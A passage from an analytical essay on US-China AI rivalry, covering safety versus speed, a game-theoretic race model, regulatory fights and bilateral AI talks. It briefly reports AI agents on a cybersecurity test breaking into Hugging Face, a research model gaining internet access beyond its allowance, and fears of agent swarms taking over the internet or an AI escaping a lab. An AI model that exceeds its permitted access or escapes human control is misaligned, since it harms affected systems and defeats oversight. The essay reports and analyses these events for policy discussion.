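Schmidt has called for both rivalry and cooperation since leaving the commission. In a 2022 essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he wrote that rivals should explore limits on AI capabilities "even as they compete". The next year he opposed a six-month pause in AI development because it would "simply benefit China" (Fortune, 2023). In July 2025 he attended a conference in Shanghai where business leaders urged more cooperation on AI, according to China Daily's *In the AI age, what will shape the future* (2025). That December TIME published his essay *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race* (2025). In the print version, *How the U.S. Can Lead* (2025), he described "multiple overlapping contests" and wrote that AGI "could shift the global balance of power", nearly the same claim the commissioners had made about narrow AI in 2019.

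Others have settled on a similar mixture of competition and cooperation. In *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI*, Raimondo (2026) argued for outcompeting China on the technology while working with it on the risks. As commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo had run the department that issued the chip controls. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, Liang (2026) asked whether the two powers could compete and cooperate without permanent confrontation.

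Schmidt made his most conciliatory reported remarks on 22 October 2026, at the Masters of Scale business summit in San Francisco. According to a brief Chinese-language item in China Daily, *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026), he said that the rivalry was not zero-sum and that China was not America's enemy. He also put China about six months behind the United States in AI and expected most of the world's countries to end up using Chinese models. China Daily is state-owned and has an interest in promoting this message, so the emphasis may not be Schmidt's, but the account is consistent with his 2019 advice to work with competitors.

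## Safety versus speed in a competition with China

In the interim report, the commissioners worried about moving both too fast and too slowly. They listed accidents among the threats from AI (p. 12). They warned that some countries might lower their safety standards and adopt AI before it was ready, and that systems that worked in testing could fail in messier conditions. Several AI systems reacting to each other could also have "unpredictable and catastrophic outcomes".

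Four pages later, the commission feared that debate over ethics would "paralyze AI development". It argued that inaction raised as many ethical problems as using AI, and on page 17 it found an "ethical imperative to accelerate the fielding" of systems that were safe, reliable and secure. On page 33 it admitted that fielding AI quickly conflicts with making it reliable, but it did not accept this as a reason to do nothing.

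All of this is consistent as long as AI can be both safe and quick to build. The commissioners did not say whether safety or speed should take priority when another month of testing would shorten America's lead by a month.

### The case for speed

Those who put speed first usually argue that China makes caution unaffordable. Their argument has three premises:

1. China will not slow down if the United States does.
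2. A Chinese lead would be worse than the extra risk of an accident that comes with hurrying.
3. Safety rules cost enough speed to endanger the American lead.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines a racing country as one whose main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. To that end, it should avoid rules that slow its own laboratories and try to slow those of its rivals. The 2019 commissioners were not racing in this sense, because they had set AGI aside. A country can also adopt one of these policies without the other. Anthropic, for example, wants both chip controls on China and safety rules at home.

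The history of nuclear testing partly supports the claim that a rival will not slow down. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty, and the Soviet Union abruptly resumed in September 1961. But in 1963 the three countries signed a treaty against tests in the air, in space and under water. They kept to it, partly because each could detect the others' explosions from far away. AI training is harder to detect than a nuclear explosion, though the largest runs need chips and electricity in quantities that are hard to hide.

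Theorists disagree about whether the danger itself would restrain the two countries. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which rivals race however large the catastrophe would be. The reasoning is that a country has no reason to hold back if its rival will risk a shared catastrophe anyway, while hurrying can prevent the loss of finishing second. Restraint therefore depends largely on whether each government expects the other to match it.

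Because China is a follower, its laboratories would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. They would still close the gap if they kept up their present pace.

Nobody has the numbers needed to support the claim that a Chinese lead would be worse than an accident. Suppose that hurrying adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster and takes 20 points off the chance of a Chinese lead. Hurrying is then worthwhile only if a Chinese lead would be at least a quarter as bad as the disaster. People may easily accept that if they think of the disaster as a failed weapon or a crashed power grid, but probably not if they think of it as human extinction.

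Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI. According to *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears a Chinese lead because China is "currently autocratic and operates a high-tech surveillance state". That is a strong reason to fear for people living under the Chinese government, but a weaker reason to expect China to dominate everyone else. The commissioners noted on page 12 that at least 74 other countries, many of them liberal democracies, were using AI for surveillance.

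In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. One reply is that AI might become powerful enough to outweigh these and give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Bauschard then asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control such a system. This is a serious difficulty for the case for speed, because more powerful AI would make an accident worse as well as a Chinese lead.

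Safety rules vary enormously in how much they slow AI development. Publishing a safety plan takes a few people's time, whereas a ban on training above a certain size could cause years of delay. Some precautions may even help a country get ahead, since the commissioners warned that users would lose faith in AI without "trust and reliability". If Ding is right about diffusion, that loss of faith would set a country back.

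China also regulates AI. Since August 2023, its companies have had to assess the security of many generative AI services and register them before offering them to the public. The rules mostly concern political content and do little to address catastrophic accidents, so they are not a model for AI safety. But Chinese companies have obeyed the rules and still come within a few months of their American competitors.

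### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the trade-off between safety and speed as a game in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

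A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At an enmity of 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the difference between them the lead. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s minus the lead. That figure is also roughly what the second team can expect to gain from overtaking, because it is the chance that its AI would work. If the second team stays behind, it can expect s × (1 − e), the chance that the leader succeeds multiplied by what that success is worth to it. Staying behind is at least as good as long as s is no higher than the lead divided by enmity. The leader can therefore afford this much safety and no more:

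safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

chance of disaster = 1 − safety

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

With a lead of 0.25 and complete enmity, the chance of disaster is 75 percent. Halving the enmity lowers it to 50 percent, and then doubling the lead lowers it to zero. People who want a larger American lead and people who fear hostile talk about China can both cite this model. It gives less support to policies that increase both the lead and the enmity. If chip controls doubled a lead of 0.25 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster would stay at 50 percent.

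In the model, teams can also be safer when they know less about each other's capabilities and their own. For two completely hostile teams with capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give zero chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The chance rises to about 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and to about 42 percent if each knows both teams' capabilities. A team that cannot see that a rival is close has less reason to cut corners. Researchers now publish the gap between American and Chinese AI models to the day, so the real contest is closer to the most dangerous of these cases. But Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

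Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out uncertain estimates of capability, varying levels of enmity between teams, and how gradually a real race would unfold. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster harms every team equally. An accident with a military drone would harm some teams more than others.

Other omissions matter more for policy. In the model, the leader always uses its lead to be safer, though a real leader could use it to get further ahead. No team in the model can do research that reduces how much safety slows it down. The teams also correspond better to companies than to countries. The closest rival of a leading American laboratory is usually another American laboratory, so a large national lead over China would not by itself give any of them time to be careful. The figures in the table are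 not forecasts, since nobody knows how to convert a lead of three months into the model's units.

### China as an argument against regulation

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Schmidt's objection that this would help China had some merit. No Chinese company yet had a model as good as GPT-4, so Chinese laboratories could have kept catching up without breaking the letter's terms. But they took about a year or more to match GPT-4, so a six-month pause would probably have narrowed the American lead without ending it.

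Opponents of California's SB 1047 made the argument next. The bill, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that such rules should come from the federal government because AI mattered so much to national security and American competitiveness. Some venture capitalists said more bluntly that the bill would help China. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but mainly because it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety plans, and American companies have kept their lead since.

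In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. In May the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance whether America could pause if AI became dangerous. Vance replied that he did not know, because China might not pause too.

That same month the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Its supporters argued that fifty different sets of rules would handicap American companies against China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, but President Trump took up the argument in November and signed an executive order against state AI laws in December. A patchwork of laws does burden companies, especially small ones, but a single strict federal law would remove that burden just as well as a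 weak one.

### Pacing the frontier

On 12 September 2026 the head of a leading American laboratory called for the AI industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He also cited a July incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

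Amodei proposed that every leading company let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees, and he committed Anthropic to this at once. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He argued that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

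A year is about four times the present lag between the best public American models and the best Chinese open-weight model. Although pacing development does not mean halting it, American companies would probably lose their lead if they alone slowed down by that much. Amodei therefore combined his plan with a demand that Washington stop selling powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. China's commerce ministry rejected the essay, but this is weak evidence that China will not slow down, since Amodei had offered it a slower race in which it would stay behind.

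Critics in the West made the opposite complaint. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with Trump, who was posting about winning that week. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

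According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had by then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed training without live internet access and now has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. The pause lasted 11 days, about an eighth of the lag behind American models that Raschka measured in December. OpenAI paused without waiting for a promise from China, and America kept its lead. So the claim that safety slows development too much is false for short pauses, though it may be true for long ones.

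In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. He shared much of the fear of China behind the case for speed, but he wanted to slow down. He called for laws requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, along with speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely.

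### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments had discussed the risks of AI before. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that American and Chinese teams discussed AI again during trade consultations in September 2026. Xi then came to Washington for a three-day summit with Trump.

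The summit led to agreements between the governments to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with an exchange due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's announcement of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which uses Trump's new name for AI in general, and the Chinese government's version, which calls it an AI dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed on the new name.

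Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts considered the steps important. On AI, the two countries promised to talk, but they agreed to no limit on training and no way for either to check what the other is doing. A channel for incidents could still be useful. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from treating it as an act of war. The commissioners had favoured talks of this kind with China and Russia in their 2019 interim report (pp. 46–47).

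On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced the start of the dialogue. That month Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The essay argued that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet that authoritative.

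The essay makes it harder to argue that Chinese leaders do not see the danger of losing control of AI, although it is not official policy and they have an interest in encouraging American caution. Any agreement would still need a way to check compliance, because a government that fears this danger can also fear that its rival will cheat.

Trump's position also shifted slightly that month. Reuters reported that in early November he said he did not mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave America far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Limits that bound both countries, and that each could verify, would be less likely to leave America far behind China than limits on American companies alone.
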